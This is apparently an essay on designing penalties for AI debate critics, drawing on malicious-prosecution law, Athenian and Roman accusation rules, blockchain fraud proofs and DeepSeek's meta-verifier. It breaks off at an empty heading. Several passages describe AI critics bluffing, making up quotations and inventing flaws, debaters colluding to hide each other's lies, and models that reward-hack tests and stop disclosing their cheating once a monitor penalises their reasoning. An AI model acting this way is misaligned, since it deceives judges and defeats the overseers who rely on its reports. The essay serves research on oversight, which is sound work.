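In 2014, Larry Thompson's relative, who apparently had a mental illness, told emergency services that Thompson was sexually abusing his baby. Police entered his Brooklyn apartment without a warrant and arrested him for resisting arrest and obstructing them. Medical staff found no signs of abuse. The charges were dismissed before trial without explanation, and Thompson sued the police for malicious prosecution under a federal civil rights law. The lower courts rejected his claim because the dismissal did not positively indicate his innocence.

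In *Thompson v. Clark* (2022), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a prosecution ends favourably for the accused if it ends without a conviction. They reasoned that otherwise a person's right to sue could depend on whether a prosecutor or judge happened to give a reason for dropping the charges. They added that police officers would still be protected, partly because Thompson had to show that the officers he sued lacked probable cause.

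A debate judge may likewise reject an accusation without deciding that it is untrue. Under the rule in *Thompson*, the rejection would be enough to start an inquiry into the accuser's conduct. This low bar is acceptable only because the other requirements come after it.

In *Parrish v. Latham & Watkins*, the California Supreme Court said that an accuser who wins after a hearing on the merits ordinarily had probable cause, even if a later ruling overturns the result. In a debate, this rule would protect a critic whose accusation convinced the judge at first and failed only after the generator replied. The rule makes sense if the judge is hard to fool. DeepMind's weakened judge believed made-up quotations, so the rule would have protected some of the critic's worst bluffs.

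### Probable cause without reading the accuser's mind

*Sheldon Appel* began with the sale of a 42-unit apartment building. The Sheldon Appel Company bought it for $2.75 million and promised the sellers 47% of anything above $3.75 million that it made by selling the apartments individually. It had estimated that individual sales would bring in well over $4.9 million, which would have given the sellers more than $540,000, but it then offered the whole building for $4 million. The sellers feared that a bulk sale would deprive them of their share.

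Their law firm, Albert & Oliker, went to court claiming a lien, which would have made the building security for the money, and recorded a public notice of the claim. A judge removed the notice, and the claim failed. The company sued the firm for malicious prosecution, pointing out that the lawyer responsible had less than a year's experience and had originally reported spending just over four hours on the work. A jury awarded the company $82,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages.

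The California Supreme Court ruled for the law firm. It held that the test was whether any reasonable attorney would have thought the claim tenable, given the facts the firm knew. The firm had probable cause because at least one earlier decision had suggested that sellers in a similar position might have a lien. Although the sellers were wrong about the lien, they had been right that the company would owe them money, and they won more than $720,000 in a separate lawsuit over the contract.

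Under this test, it doesn't matter whether the lawyer believed in the claim or researched it properly. The court reasoned that if the claim was tenable, the company could have faced the same lawsuit from a more thorough lawyer. It also worried that lawyers would otherwise do unnecessary research just to create a record of diligence in case their opponents sued them. Rule 11's objective test, by contrast, requires a reasonable inquiry.

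An accuser's knowledge of the facts is still relevant, but their opinion about whether those facts are sufficient for probable cause is not. The court discussed an earlier case in which Shenk had tried to have Mabel Franzen declared insane. He said that she had threatened his wife and children, and she denied it. If Shenk had invented the threats, he knew of no facts that supported his accusation, so a jury had to decide whether the threats had happened before a judge could rule on probable cause.

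For an AI debater, probable cause could be judged on the evidence it had when it made the accusation. A reviewer would read the question, the solution and the debate up to that point, and decide whether a competent critic could reasonably have made the accusation. To avoid hindsight bias, the reviewer should not see the generator's reply or the judge's verdict.

This reviewer should probably not be the debate judge. California has judges, not jurors, decide whether an accuser had probable cause, because jurors may confuse a claim that failed with one that was never tenable. A weak AI judge could easily make the same mistake, especially just after rejecting the accusation.

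Ignoring the accuser's research may also be less harmful in training than in court. A critic that guesses will sometimes be right by luck, but over thousands of debates its unsupported accusations will bring penalties, which already give it a reason to check. Grading the checks directly could have the effect the court feared, with critics learning to write out checks that make them look careful but don't affect what they say.

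### What malice means

An accuser can lack probable cause and still be sincere, so the law also requires malice. Malice here means deliberately misusing the legal process, rather than ill will as in everyday speech. In *Willers v Joyce and another* (2016), the UK Supreme Court gave as the most obvious example someone who sues knowing that the claim has no foundation. Chief Justice Hobart described such a suit in 1618 as "utterly without ground of truth, and that certainly known to himself". Malice also covers someone who doesn't care whether the claim has any support and sues to gain something else.

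An accuser can act maliciously while believing the accusation. After a hurricane in the Cayman Islands, Frank Delessio, an insurance officer, had his company sue Alastair Paterson, a surveyor, for fraud. Delessio believed Paterson was guilty, but he knew that the report he relied on was not a proper basis for the allegation. He strongly disliked Paterson and had said he would drive him out of business. The company dropped the claims days before the trial. In 2013, the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the Cayman Islands, ruled three to two that Paterson could recover damages.

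Lord Mance, a dissenting judge in *Willers*, was uneasy about making liability depend on an accuser's main motive. He would more readily have accepted a rule that depended on whether the accuser realised the claim was unfounded.

His version suits AI debate better, because training a critic to win gives every accusation the same motive. If trying to defeat the generator counted as malice, even the critic that exposed the altered quotation in the footbridge case would be malicious. A debate designer can ignore motive and ask whether the critic knew its accusation was untrue or unsupported.

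### Should this liability cover civil lawsuits?

The judges in *Willers* split five to four on whether English law should allow these claims over ordinary civil lawsuits. Peter Willers had been the businessman Albert Gubay's right-hand man for more than 20 years before Gubay dismissed him. One of Gubay's companies then sued Willers over the cost of an earlier lawsuit, which Willers said he had pursued on Gubay's instructions. The company abandoned the case two weeks before trial. Willers had spent £3.9 million on his defence and recovered £1.7 million. He claimed that the lawsuit was part of a campaign to harm him, and the judges had to decide whether that claim could go to trial.

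Lord Toulson, writing for the majority, thought it unjust to deny a remedy to someone deliberately injured by a groundless case. The minority argued that people with honest claims might be too afraid to sue. Toulson replied that they already faced uncertainty, expense and the risk of paying extra costs for improper conduct. He thought one more risk was unlikely to change their minds, and said there was no way to test whether it would. Anyone suing over a groundless case would have to prove both malice and a lack of probable cause, so he expected few to find it easy to win.

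Lord Neuberger thought that a ruthless defendant could use the new remedy to scare off an honest claimant by threatening to sue for malicious prosecution. He also thought that lawsuits might take longer and cost more as each side gathered evidence for a second case. He pointed to the rules that let English courts order lawyers to pay for costs they had wasted. Parties had spent large sums applying for these orders, often unsuccessfully, despite warnings from senior judges.

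The judges also disagreed about whether evidence of deterrence was necessary. In an earlier case, Lord Wilson had wanted such evidence before giving the argument much weight. Lord Mance answered that nobody could have collected it, since people had long assumed such lawsuits were impossible. Both sides were therefore relying on judgement. Neuberger's example is the closest they came to evidence, and it resembles the American experience with groundless requests for sanctions. It shows that a remedy for misconduct can itself produce wasteful disputes, but not how many honest people would decide not to sue.

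Debate designers can avoid much of the problem Neuberger described. In court, the person who lost money has to bring the second case, but designers can review failed accusations themselves during training. The generator then never has to accuse the critic of bad faith and can't intimidate it by threatening to. The concern about deterring honest accusers remains, because the critic still learns from whatever penalty the review imposes.

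Mance and Neuberger also argued that the same logic would make people liable for defending a case maliciously. Toulson saw a clear difference between starting a case and taking a bad-faith step during it. That difference matters less in a debate, where the generator can also mislead the judge, for instance by dismissing an accusation it knows to be true. A reviewer who examines what the critic knew could also examine what the generator knew.

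### Why prosecutors have immunity

American law gives prosecutors much more protection. In 1961, a robber shot and killed a man who ran a market in Los Angeles. Three witnesses identified Paul Imbler as the gunman, and a jury convicted him and sentenced him to death. The prosecutor, Richard Pachtman, later wrote to California's governor about new witnesses who supported Imbler's alibi and reasons to doubt the main witness's background. California's highest court refused to overturn the conviction, but a federal court later found eight instances of misconduct by the state, six of which involved misleading or false testimony by that witness.

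Once free, Imbler sued Pachtman and several police officers for $2.7 million each. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors have absolute immunity from civil rights lawsuits seeking damages for starting a prosecution or presenting the state's case. This applies even if the prosecutor was malicious or dishonest.

The justices expected that defendants would often sue out of resentment, and that defending these lawsuits would take up prosecutors' time. They thought even honest prosecutors could lose, because courts often disagree about whether a prosecutor should have recognised false testimony. Prosecutors might also avoid close cases in which witnesses contradicted each other, so juries would never hear the evidence. The court adopted an earlier judge's conclusion that it was "better to leave unredressed the wrongs done by dishonest officers" than to make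 honest ones fear retaliation.

The U.S. Supreme Court added in a footnote that personal liability could discourage prosecutors from disclosing evidence of innocence. Pachtman's letter had helped start the process that freed Imbler. If Pachtman had expected to be sued over what the letter revealed, he would have had a reason not to write it.

The Supreme Court said that criminal law and professional discipline would still restrain prosecutors. But the Center for Public Integrity (2003) cites later research finding that prosecutors rarely faced discipline for courtroom misconduct. Boston University's *The Idiosyncrasies of Imbler* (2024) lists conduct that courts have held immune, including presenting fabricated evidence and withholding evidence of innocence in a death penalty case. It also says that Pachtman withheld evidence supporting Imbler's alibi. The Supreme Court's account is more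 favourable to Pachtman, and the justices declined to say which lower court had judged his conduct correctly.

The immunity protects a prosecutor's work in court, but not everything a prosecutor does. The U.S. Supreme Court later held that it covers taking part in a probable-cause hearing but not giving legal advice to the police.

A penalty of zero is the closest equivalent to immunity for a debate critic. DeepMind's critic faced no penalty for untrue statements, and it learned to bluff. The argument for immunity in *Imbler* assumes that something else will discourage dishonesty, but a critic rewarded for every vote it wins has no professional duty or fear of prosecution to hold it back.

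### Applying the tests to a debater

The table shows how the tests apply to the four accusations in the footbridge case, assuming that the generator had quoted from the page containing the later strain reading. That quotation gives the critic some evidence that the generator knew about the reading.

| Accusation | Did it fail? | Did the critic have probable cause? | Did the critic know it was untrue? | Result |
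|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator altered a quotation | No | Yes | No, it was true | No penalty |
| The generator knew that the strain reading was outdated | Yes | Yes | No, it was true | No penalty |
| The load calculation is wrong | No | No, a competent critic could see that it was right | Possibly | No penalty, because the judge believed it |
| The generator made up the May inspection | Yes | No, the inspection is in the appendix | Only if it had noticed the appendix | A penalty only if it knew |

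These rules protect the hard but legitimate challenge about the strain reading, but they don't apply to the false accusation about the load calculation, because the judge upheld it. Similarly, an innocent person can't sue for malicious prosecution while their conviction stands. Designers could address this by having a stronger reviewer check a sample of successful accusations too.

The result for the May inspection depends on whether the critic had read the appendix, so a reviewer would need evidence of what it had read.

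### Can a debater's reasoning reveal its intent?

The most obvious evidence is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A critic might write, "The appendix lists a May inspection, but the judge may not look there." Human accusers rarely leave such a clear record.

Reading a model's reasoning can make its cheating easier to catch. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, used as a monitor, caught 95% of cases when it could read the first model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions.

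But a model's written reasoning often omits things that influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints about the answers into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These are older models, and neither study involved debate. Still, the results suggest that a written admission is good evidence of bad faith, but that innocent-looking reasoning does little to show good faith.

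Penalising what a model's reasoning reveals can make the reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues also tried reducing the model's reward whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about its plans, so the monitor missed much of the cheating. This can happen without the model deciding to hide anything. If two critics make the same bluff and only one writes that it is bluffing, the other earns more reward, and training makes reasoning that leaves out the bluff more common. The researchers recommended against strong pressure on a model's reasoning, even if this means accepting some misbehaviour that such pressure might have reduced.

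A critic could also avoid learning anything incriminating by not checking its accusation, much as Judge Underhill feared lawyers would do under a bad-faith test. English law addresses this because not caring whether an accusation has any support can count as malice. But a reviewer would then have to distinguish indifference from an honest oversight, and the critic's reasoning might look the same in both cases.

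### Does intent matter in training?

A numerical example shows what a designer gives up by requiring proof of intent. In the earlier example, where a successful accusation earns 1 and the judge believes one bluff in five, the average penalty for a failed bluff must be at least 0.25. Suppose a reviewer finds a lack of probable cause in 80% of failed false accusations, whether the critic was lying or careless, and mistakenly finds the same lack in 10% of true accusations that failed.

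If a lack of probable cause is enough to make an accuser liable, the penalty has to be about 0.31. A false accusation then earns nothing on average, and a true accusation that fails loses only 0.03 on average.

Suppose the reviewer must also find proof in the critic's reasoning that it knew the accusation was untrue. If this proof appears for a quarter of deliberate bluffs, only 20% of failed bluffs meet both tests, so the penalty has to rise to 1.25. Suppose the reviewer also mistakenly finds such proof for one in twenty critics that were careless or right. True accusations that fail now lose less than 0.01 on average, so honest accusers are slightly better off. But careless false accusations that fail lose only 0.05 on average. Since one in five succeeds, the critic gains an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16 per careless false accusation. A deliberate bluffer gains as much if it learns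 to write reasoning that looks as innocent.

The figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values. A penalty that requires proof of intent rewards critics for not knowing whether their accusations are true, or for not recording what they know. A probable-cause standard gives them fewer ways to avoid the penalty, if the reviewer can assess the evidence.

Courts require malice for reasons that mostly don't apply to training. A finding of malicious prosecution blames a person and may cost them a lot of money, so it seems unfair to impose one for an honest mistake. A training penalty only has to change what the critic does next, so it can teach a sincere but careless critic to look in the appendix without anyone having to decide whether the critic deserved the penalty.

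Intent still matters when deciding what else to change. A critic that overlooked the appendix may need more time or a better way to search the report, whereas one that read it and lied may have learned a habit that could spread to other tasks. This was the DeepMind team's concern about rewarding misconduct. The safer arrangement is to base the penalty on probable cause and keep the critic's reasoning out of the reward, so that researchers can read the reasoning to find out which problem they have. They would still need to be careful about retraining a critic whenever its reasoning revealed a lie, because doing so repeatedly would also favour critics that wrote less about their lies.

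## What happens when every failed accuser pays?

Testing for probable cause or malice requires somebody to examine what the accuser knew, whereas an automatic penalty depends only on the verdict. Even a weak judge can therefore apply it, and the accused doesn't have to bring a second case. But honest accusers who fail are penalised as heavily as liars. How often that happens depends on who or what gives the verdict. Automatic penalties have been based on the votes of Athenian jurors and on the output of programs that check a single step of a computation.

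### The Athenian fine for losing badly

In classical Athens, private citizens brought most prosecutions, including those for offences against the whole community, such as impiety or desertion. These public cases took a full day each, before at least 501 jurors. Harris (1999), in *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law*, explains that a prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes had to pay a fine of 1,000 drachmas and lost the right to bring public cases. Jurors earned half a drachma a day, so the fine equalled 2,000 days of jury pay.

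The fine was automatic, but most losing prosecutors could escape it. With 501 jurors, a prosecutor needed only 101 votes to avoid it. Suppose a prosecutor had a 40% chance of winning, a 50% chance of losing with at least a fifth of the votes, and a 10% chance of getting less than a fifth. The 1,000-drachma fine would cost that prosecutor 100 drachmas on average, whereas the same fine for every defeat would cost 600.

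Bebchuk and Chang's proposal to penalise only plaintiffs who lose by a wide margin follows the same idea. Such a threshold works better with a large jury than a small one. If each of 501 jurors independently has a 30% chance of siding with the accuser, the chance of the accuser getting less than a fifth of the votes is below one in a million. With the eight votes used in the DeepMind debates and the same 30% chance, a critic would get less than a fifth, meaning one vote or none, about 26% of the time. Neither figure is realistic, because jurors who hear the same speeches, or eight runs of one model with the same blind spots, don't vote independently. Still, a small panel is more likely to punish a moderately convincing accusation by chance.

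Harris contrasts the Athenian rule with English law in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when private parties also brought most prosecutions. In Athens, the accused only had to win by a wide margin for the accuser to be penalised, whereas in England an acquitted person had to sue for malicious prosecution. Harris cites the historian Douglas Hay, who found no such lawsuits among more than 3,000 civil cases from four sample years between 1740 and 1815. Some people may have had no grounds to sue, but others probably gave up because damages were hard to win.

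The cost of losing varied with the type of case:

| Type of case | What a losing accuser paid |
|---|---|
| Private suit over more than 1,000 drachmas | The winner's court fee of 30 drachmas |
| Some private suits | A sixth of the amount claimed |
| Claim that a person held as a slave was free | 500 drachmas to the owner and 500 to the treasury |
| Most public cases, with less than a fifth of the votes | 1,000 drachmas and the loss of the right to prosecute |
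| Impeachment, before the rule changed | Nothing |

The penalty for claiming that someone was wrongly held as a slave seems especially likely to have discouraged true accusations, because the citizen who made the claim risked the money while the captive had the most to gain. No record shows how many accusations the penalties prevented, whether true or false, and historians can't work it out because they don't even know how many public charges Athenians brought each month.

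Losing the right to prosecute could matter more than the fine. In *For Euxenippus* (translated in 1954), the orator Hypereides describes how a man called Tisis claimed that an estate of more than 60 talents, or 360,000 drachmas, was public property. Successful accusers in such cases could receive a share of the property, so a fine of less than 0.3% of its value would have been a small risk. Tisis had promised to go after another fortune next, but he won less than a fifth of the votes and lost the right to bring such cases. A similar ban would deter an AI critic less if the critic were rewarded for each debate separately, because the critic would have no stake in later debates.

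### Disputes over the ban and withdrawn charges

Historians disagree about how much a failed prosecutor lost. Mogens Hansen argued that the ban covered only cases of the same type and that Athenians often ignored it. He cited Euboulides, who had reportedly lost an impiety case by a wide margin but later appeared in court as a prosecutor. Harris answers that the report comes from an opponent who offered no proof, and that in the later case Euboulides was speaking for his local district, not bringing a charge. Harris thinks the ban covered every kind of public case, and defends this view again in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases* (2019).

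Hansen also counted at least fifteen prosecutors who dropped public cases without punishment, and only four whom the Athenians punished. If he was right, the Athenians did not take the rule very seriously. Harris replies that some of these cases never involved a formal charge, and that in others the prosecutor legally withdrew the charge at a preliminary hearing. In his view, the offence was bringing a charge and then failing to turn up.

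In *Withdrawing Graphai in Ancient Athens*, Wallace accepts the broad ban for prosecutors who lost badly. But he argues that those who dropped a case usually faced only a fine, and only if someone had paid them to drop it. He points to a speech in which Epichares attacks Theocrines for abandoning a case. Epichares mentions the fine but never a ban, although a ban would have helped him prove that Theocrines had no right to prosecute. Harris considers this omission weak evidence, because Epichares also doesn't mention the ban for losing. A reconstructed fragment by the philosopher Theophrastus supports Harris, since it gives the same penalties for losing and dropping a case.

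The dispute matters for any system that lets accusers withdraw charges freely. Epichares claims that Theocrines accused a man of mistreating an orphan, then withdrew the charge after receiving 200 drachmas. If Harris is right, the withdrawal was legal and a guilty person could buy off an accuser, whereas Wallace thinks the law specifically targeted such payments.

Accusers could also bargain without money. When Stephanus sued Phrastor over a dowry, Phrastor charged him with passing off a foreigner's daughter as a citizen's, and they agreed to drop both cases. Two AI debaters could learn to make a similar deal. Suppose each has caught the other lying, and for each upheld accusation the accuser gains 1 point and the liar loses 2. If both persist, each ends up with −1, so both do better by withdrawing and scoring 0, and the judge hears about neither lie. They can both benefit because the liar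 loses more than the accuser gains, which could not happen in a zero-sum debate. A penalty that nobody receives therefore removes one bad incentive but may give debaters a new one, to conceal each other's lies.

### Impeachments that carried no risk

For a long time, Athenians could bring an impeachment, or *eisangelia*, without risking a penalty if it failed. The procedure covered serious threats to the state, such as plots against the democracy or the betrayal of a fleet. The Athenians presumably wanted to hear about treason even from people who weren't sure they could prove it.

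Prosecutors began to use impeachment for other offences. Phillips (2006), in *Why Was Lycophron Prosecuted by Eisangelia?*, discusses Lycophron, whom prosecutors impeached for allegedly seducing a woman. They argued that he had subverted the democracy by breaking the law. Lycophron complained that they could have used an ordinary public case but chose impeachment because it carried no risk and let them exaggerate the offence.

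In *For Euxenippus*, Hypereides says that impeachments once concerned men accused of betraying ships and cities. He complains that Athenians are now impeaching people for hiring out flute-girls above the legal price, and his own client for reporting a dream. He was speaking for the defence, so he had good reason to make recent impeachments sound ridiculous.

The Athenians eventually introduced a penalty for failed impeachments. Phillips dates the change to 330 BC at the latest, because in *On the Crown*, a speech from that year, Demosthenes boasts that prosecutors who impeached him had won less than a fifth of the votes. Demosthenes mentions the threshold but not the fine. Pollux, a scholar writing about five centuries later, says the fine was 1,000 drachmas without a ban, and guesses that the Athenians added it because people were bringing impeachments lightly. Pollux cites Theophrastus,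 but according to the fragment that Wallace discusses, the jurors decided the penalty.

Nobody can show that the fine reduced trivial impeachments. Phillips thinks the fine was already in force when Hypereides defended Euxenippus, partly because Hypereides reused many arguments from Lycophron's defence but no longer called impeachment risk-free. If so, Hypereides was complaining about trivial impeachments after the Athenians had begun to penalise failure. Phillips also suspects that Lycophron's prosecutors cared less about avoiding risk than about making the charge sound worse. A penalty for failure would do little to stop prosecutors from exaggerating if exaggeration made them more likely to win.

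At least one kind of accusation had remained free of risk. According to Isaeus, in *On The Estate Of Pyrrhus* (translated in 1927), people who made certain denunciations to the archon, a senior official, paid no fine even if they won no votes. These denunciations protected orphans and heiresses, who could not easily bring a case themselves. A debate designer could likewise lower the penalty for the accusations that overseers most want to hear. But a critic might then present ordinary complaints as accusations of that kind, much as Lycophron's prosecutors presented seduction as subversion.

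### Roman judges asked why the accuser had failed

Under Roman law, a judge who acquitted the accused then considered why the accuser had brought the charge. The accuser was guilty of *calumnia* only if they had known the charge was false, so honest mistakes went unpunished.

The penalty depended on the judge's wording. If he told the accuser, "You have not proved your allegations", no penalty followed. If he declared the accuser guilty of *calumnia*, the legal penalty applied even if he didn't mention it. The jurist Papinian thought that rashness or uncontrolled anger was not enough for a conviction, which spared careless accusers as well as sincere ones.

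Roman law also punished accusers who colluded with the accused by hiding evidence and letting false excuses pass, and those who abandoned a case without asking the court to dismiss it. An accuser who had charged someone with several offences needed a separate dismissal for each. Because withdrawal required permission, a court could allow it for a good reason and refuse it if the accuser had taken a bribe. A debate judge could do the same only if it could tell withdrawals made for a good reason from those made for a bribe.

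Emperors also had practical reasons to be careful about punishing informers, whose accusations brought in money and removed political opponents. But the public despised informers, so the early emperors' rules had to restrain them without discouraging them too much. An accuser's penalty could depend on how useful the accusation was to the ruler as well as on whether the accuser had behaved badly.

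### The penalty the accuser had sought

Late Roman law and medieval church law also had a harsher rule, called talion, which required an accuser to promise in writing to suffer the punishment the accused had faced if the accusation failed. The two sides usually have very different amounts to gain, so exposing them to the same loss is less fair than it seems.

Suppose an accuser values a conviction at 1, the punishment for theft at −4 and execution for murder at −49. By the earlier threshold formula, the accuser needs an 80% chance of proving theft and a 98% chance of proving murder. Talion therefore discourages accusations most strongly when the crime is most serious. Matching penalties are milder in a zero-sum debate, where the accuser gains exactly what the accused loses, so the threshold is 50% whatever the stakes. An accusation of lying may still be harder to prove than one of error.

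Some historians have argued that talion made people so reluctant to accuse that officials had to take over. From the early thirteenth century, judges increasingly used inquisition, a procedure in which a court could investigate and prosecute crimes itself. Vitiello explains in *Public Justice and the Criminal Trial in Late Medieval Italy* (2016) that courts using it no longer had to depend on a private accuser who would bear the risks of prosecution. By the end of the fourteenth century, inquisition had largely replaced private accusation for major crimes in many cities, including Reggio Emilia in northern Italy.

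The explanation is plausible, but accusers had other reasons to hold back. They had to gather the evidence and pay for the prosecution, which in late thirteenth-century Bologna cost from about 12 lire to more than 145. The judge in a private accusation could not look for testimony or force witnesses to appear, so secret crimes were especially hard to prove. Pope Innocent III and others also argued that leaving crimes unpunished harmed the public. Any of these could have encouraged official prosecution even without talion.

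The change was also less clear-cut than the older account suggests. Law and Religion Forum's *Vallerani Medieval Public Justice* (2012) summarises the historian Massimo Vallerani's argument, based on court records from Perugia and Bologna, that accusation and inquisition developed together and shared many features. Vitiello adds that the Church originally designed inquisition to complement accusation, and that private parties could start inquisitions too. That they were willing to do so suggests they preferred a procedure with fewer burdens, but it does not show how much talion mattered compared with expense. Fear of talion probably contributed to the change, but the evidence that it was the main cause is much weaker. Comparing similar towns that did and did not enforce the rule would provide better evidence.

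Inquisition made it easier to come forward with incomplete evidence. In 1394, a local official near Reggio Emilia reported a theft he knew about only from hearsay. He had estimated the damage but couldn't name a thief. The judge gave him a week to investigate and, when he returned without a suspect, told him to come back if he found one. The judge then asked the victim to make inquiries too. Vitiello mentions no penalty for the official's incomplete report.

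The city even penalised some people for staying silent. A 1411 law fined doctors 20 pounds if they failed to report suspicious wounds. The city could also fine a settlement 25 pounds if its men did not chase a criminal, but the settlement owed nothing if they tried and failed to catch him. This is almost the reverse of talion, because the city penalised inaction rather than failure.

If a debater loses S for staying silent, the chance of success it needs to justify an accusation falls from C/(R + C) to (C − S)/(R + C). With R and C at 1 and S at 0.5, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. But the designer has to know that there was something to report. Otherwise, the debater loses S even when its opponent has done nothing wrong, which encourages false accusations. The doctors of Reggio Emilia had to report wounds they had seen, but did not have to say who had caused them. Designers could similarly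 ask a critic to identify a step it could not verify, without having to call it wrong.

Official prosecution also had a drawback. In a private accusation, the accuser and the accused argued before a judge with a limited role. In an inquisition, the judge also helped build the case and could use torture to obtain a confession. Vitiello describes judges who tested what witnesses told them. When villagers near Reggio Emilia said that a drunken man had frozen to death in the snow, the judge asked whether the man had enemies and whether anyone had recently disappeared. But the accused had to rely on the judge to doubt his own case. An AI overseer that both searched for faults and ruled on them would create the same dependence.

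### How blockchains use deposits

Some computer networks have a referee that can settle accusations exactly. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. Because using it directly can be expensive, networks such as Arbitrum and Optimism process transactions elsewhere and post the results to Ethereum. Others then have about a week to object before a result becomes final.

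Someone who repeats the calculation and gets a different result must post a deposit to object. The two sides then compare their records of the calculation at its midpoint and keep halving the disputed part, as in Irving and colleagues' prime-number example, until they disagree about a single instruction. This takes about 40 rounds for a trillion instructions. A program on Ethereum then carries out that instruction to determine whose result is correct.

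The losing side forfeits its deposit, and the winning side recovers its own. On Optimism, each claim in the dispute carries its own deposit, which goes to whoever refutes that claim. Arbitrum's system, BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), lets everyone who supports the correct result defend it together, so they don't each have to post the full opening deposit.

Deposit sizes have differed enormously. Arbitrum required an opening deposit of 3,600 ether, then worth more than $9 million, when it introduced BoLD on its main network in February 2025. Optimism opened disputes to everyone in June 2024 and required 0.08 ether for an opening claim, with larger deposits for later moves. The operators of these networks can change the amounts.

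A large deposit deters false claims and also makes each delay attack expensive. Every dispute can delay withdrawals, and an attacker might accept repeated losses to prolong the delay. Arbitrum previously limited disputes to approved participants for this reason, while BoLD limits the total delay.

But a deposit can exclude people who are certain they are right. A challenger who can't raise 3,600 ether can't object alone, however strong the evidence. Challengers can pool their money if they organise in time. Even a winner can't use the money during the dispute. At 3% annual interest, tying up 3,600 ether for two weeks costs about 4 ether. AI debaters don't need to raise money, so designers can avoid this problem by deducting penalties afterwards instead of requiring a deposit.

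Another weakness is that too few people may check the results. Suppose checking costs $50 a day and finding a false result earns $100,000. Checking for the reward alone is worthwhile only if false results appear more often than once every 2,000 days. So a deposit that deters cheating also removes this incentive to check. People with money on the network may check to protect themselves, but each may assume someone else is already checking.

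One remedy is to plant errors and pay whoever finds them. Truebit, an earlier system for verifying computations, did this. Designers of AI debates could also plant errors to learn whether a critic was still checking and to reveal accusations it had withheld.

The referee can also be wrong if its software is faulty. In August 2024, about two months after opening disputes to everyone, Optimism's developers temporarily limited them to approved participants because audits had found flaws in the system. Flaws like these could cause a correct challenger to lose a deposit.

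### Why an exact referee makes automatic penalties safer

An honest challenger on a blockchain can repeat the calculation before challenging to find out which result is correct. If the software works, the referee always recognises a correct result, so a challenger who has done this can't lose the deposit on the merits, however large it is. They can still lose by missing a deadline to respond.

The second protection matters because an exact referee does not help someone who is unsure. Under a heavy penalty, a mathematician who suspects an error in a long proof but can't find it would have to stay silent, even though the referee could recognise the error once someone pointed to it.

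When the judge can make mistakes, an automatic penalty also penalises accusations that are true but hard to prove. A debater that is certain and right incurs no penalty if the judge is always correct. If the judge upholds only 60% of true accusations of this kind, a penalty of 2 means the debater incurs an average of 0.8 per accusation. Increasing the penalty to stop bluffs increases this average in proportion, and the average is highest for the accusations that the judge is least able to assess.

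Dividing a dispute into smaller steps can make the judge more reliable, but only if the last step has a definite answer. A blockchain program can check whether a result follows from a set of transactions, but not whether one of those transactions was part of a fraud. In the footbridge case, the debaters could split the load calculation into individual sums and check the disputed one with a calculator. This wouldn't work for the charge that the generator knew the strain reading was out of date, because no calculation shows what the generator knew.

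An automatic penalty would therefore be reasonable for a critic that claims the generator made a particular arithmetic mistake or altered a quotation that a text search can find, because the critic could run the same check before making the claim.

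## Can training punish invented flaws without silencing real ones?

An automatic penalty suits accusations that a program can check, but most faults in a long argument cannot be checked this way. For these, developers can train a second model to check whether the faults a critic reports exist, and base the critic's reward on the result. Researchers call this meta-verification. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used it to train a critic that grades mathematical proofs without an opponent.

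### The right score for an invented reason

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a model that could write rigorous proofs. Because a final answer can't show whether a proof is sound, they first trained a verifier, which reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

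1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as it used the required format.

This reward does not depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier that gives it 0 earns the full reward even if it blames a correct step instead. Anyone who relied on its report would then repair the wrong step.

To close the loophole, mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those grades. The meta-verifier first checks whether the proof contains what the analysis attributes to it, which should catch made-up quotations. It then checks whether each reported fault is real and whether the analysis's score fits the faults. An analysis gets 0 if none of the faults it reports are real and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it describes them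 inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't match them.

The team then trained the verifier again with this grade as an extra factor:

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's grade.

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score can't make up for an invented reason. The table shows the rewards if the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Proof | What the verifier does | Old reward | New reward |
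|---|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | Reports the real flaw and gives 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatally flawed | Invents a flaw and gives 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Reports the real flaw and an invented one, and gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fatally flawed | Reports nothing and gives 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid | Reports nothing and gives 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Valid | Invents a minor flaw and gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were as accurate as before. This is encouraging, but training had rewarded the verifier for earning high grades from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

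The grade also doesn't measure how often the verifier invents flaws. An average of 0.85 could mean that 15% of analyses contained only invented flaws, or that 30% mixed real and invented ones. The meta-verifier's instructions also require it to accept the fault-finding in any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, so a verifier could improve its average by reporting fewer flaws. The unchanged scoring accuracy suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale, since a verifier that stopped reporting flaws would have passed bad proofs. Still, overall accuracy could stay the same if the verifier missed slightly more real flaws but rejected slightly fewer valid proofs.

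### What happens when the meta-verifier is wrong?

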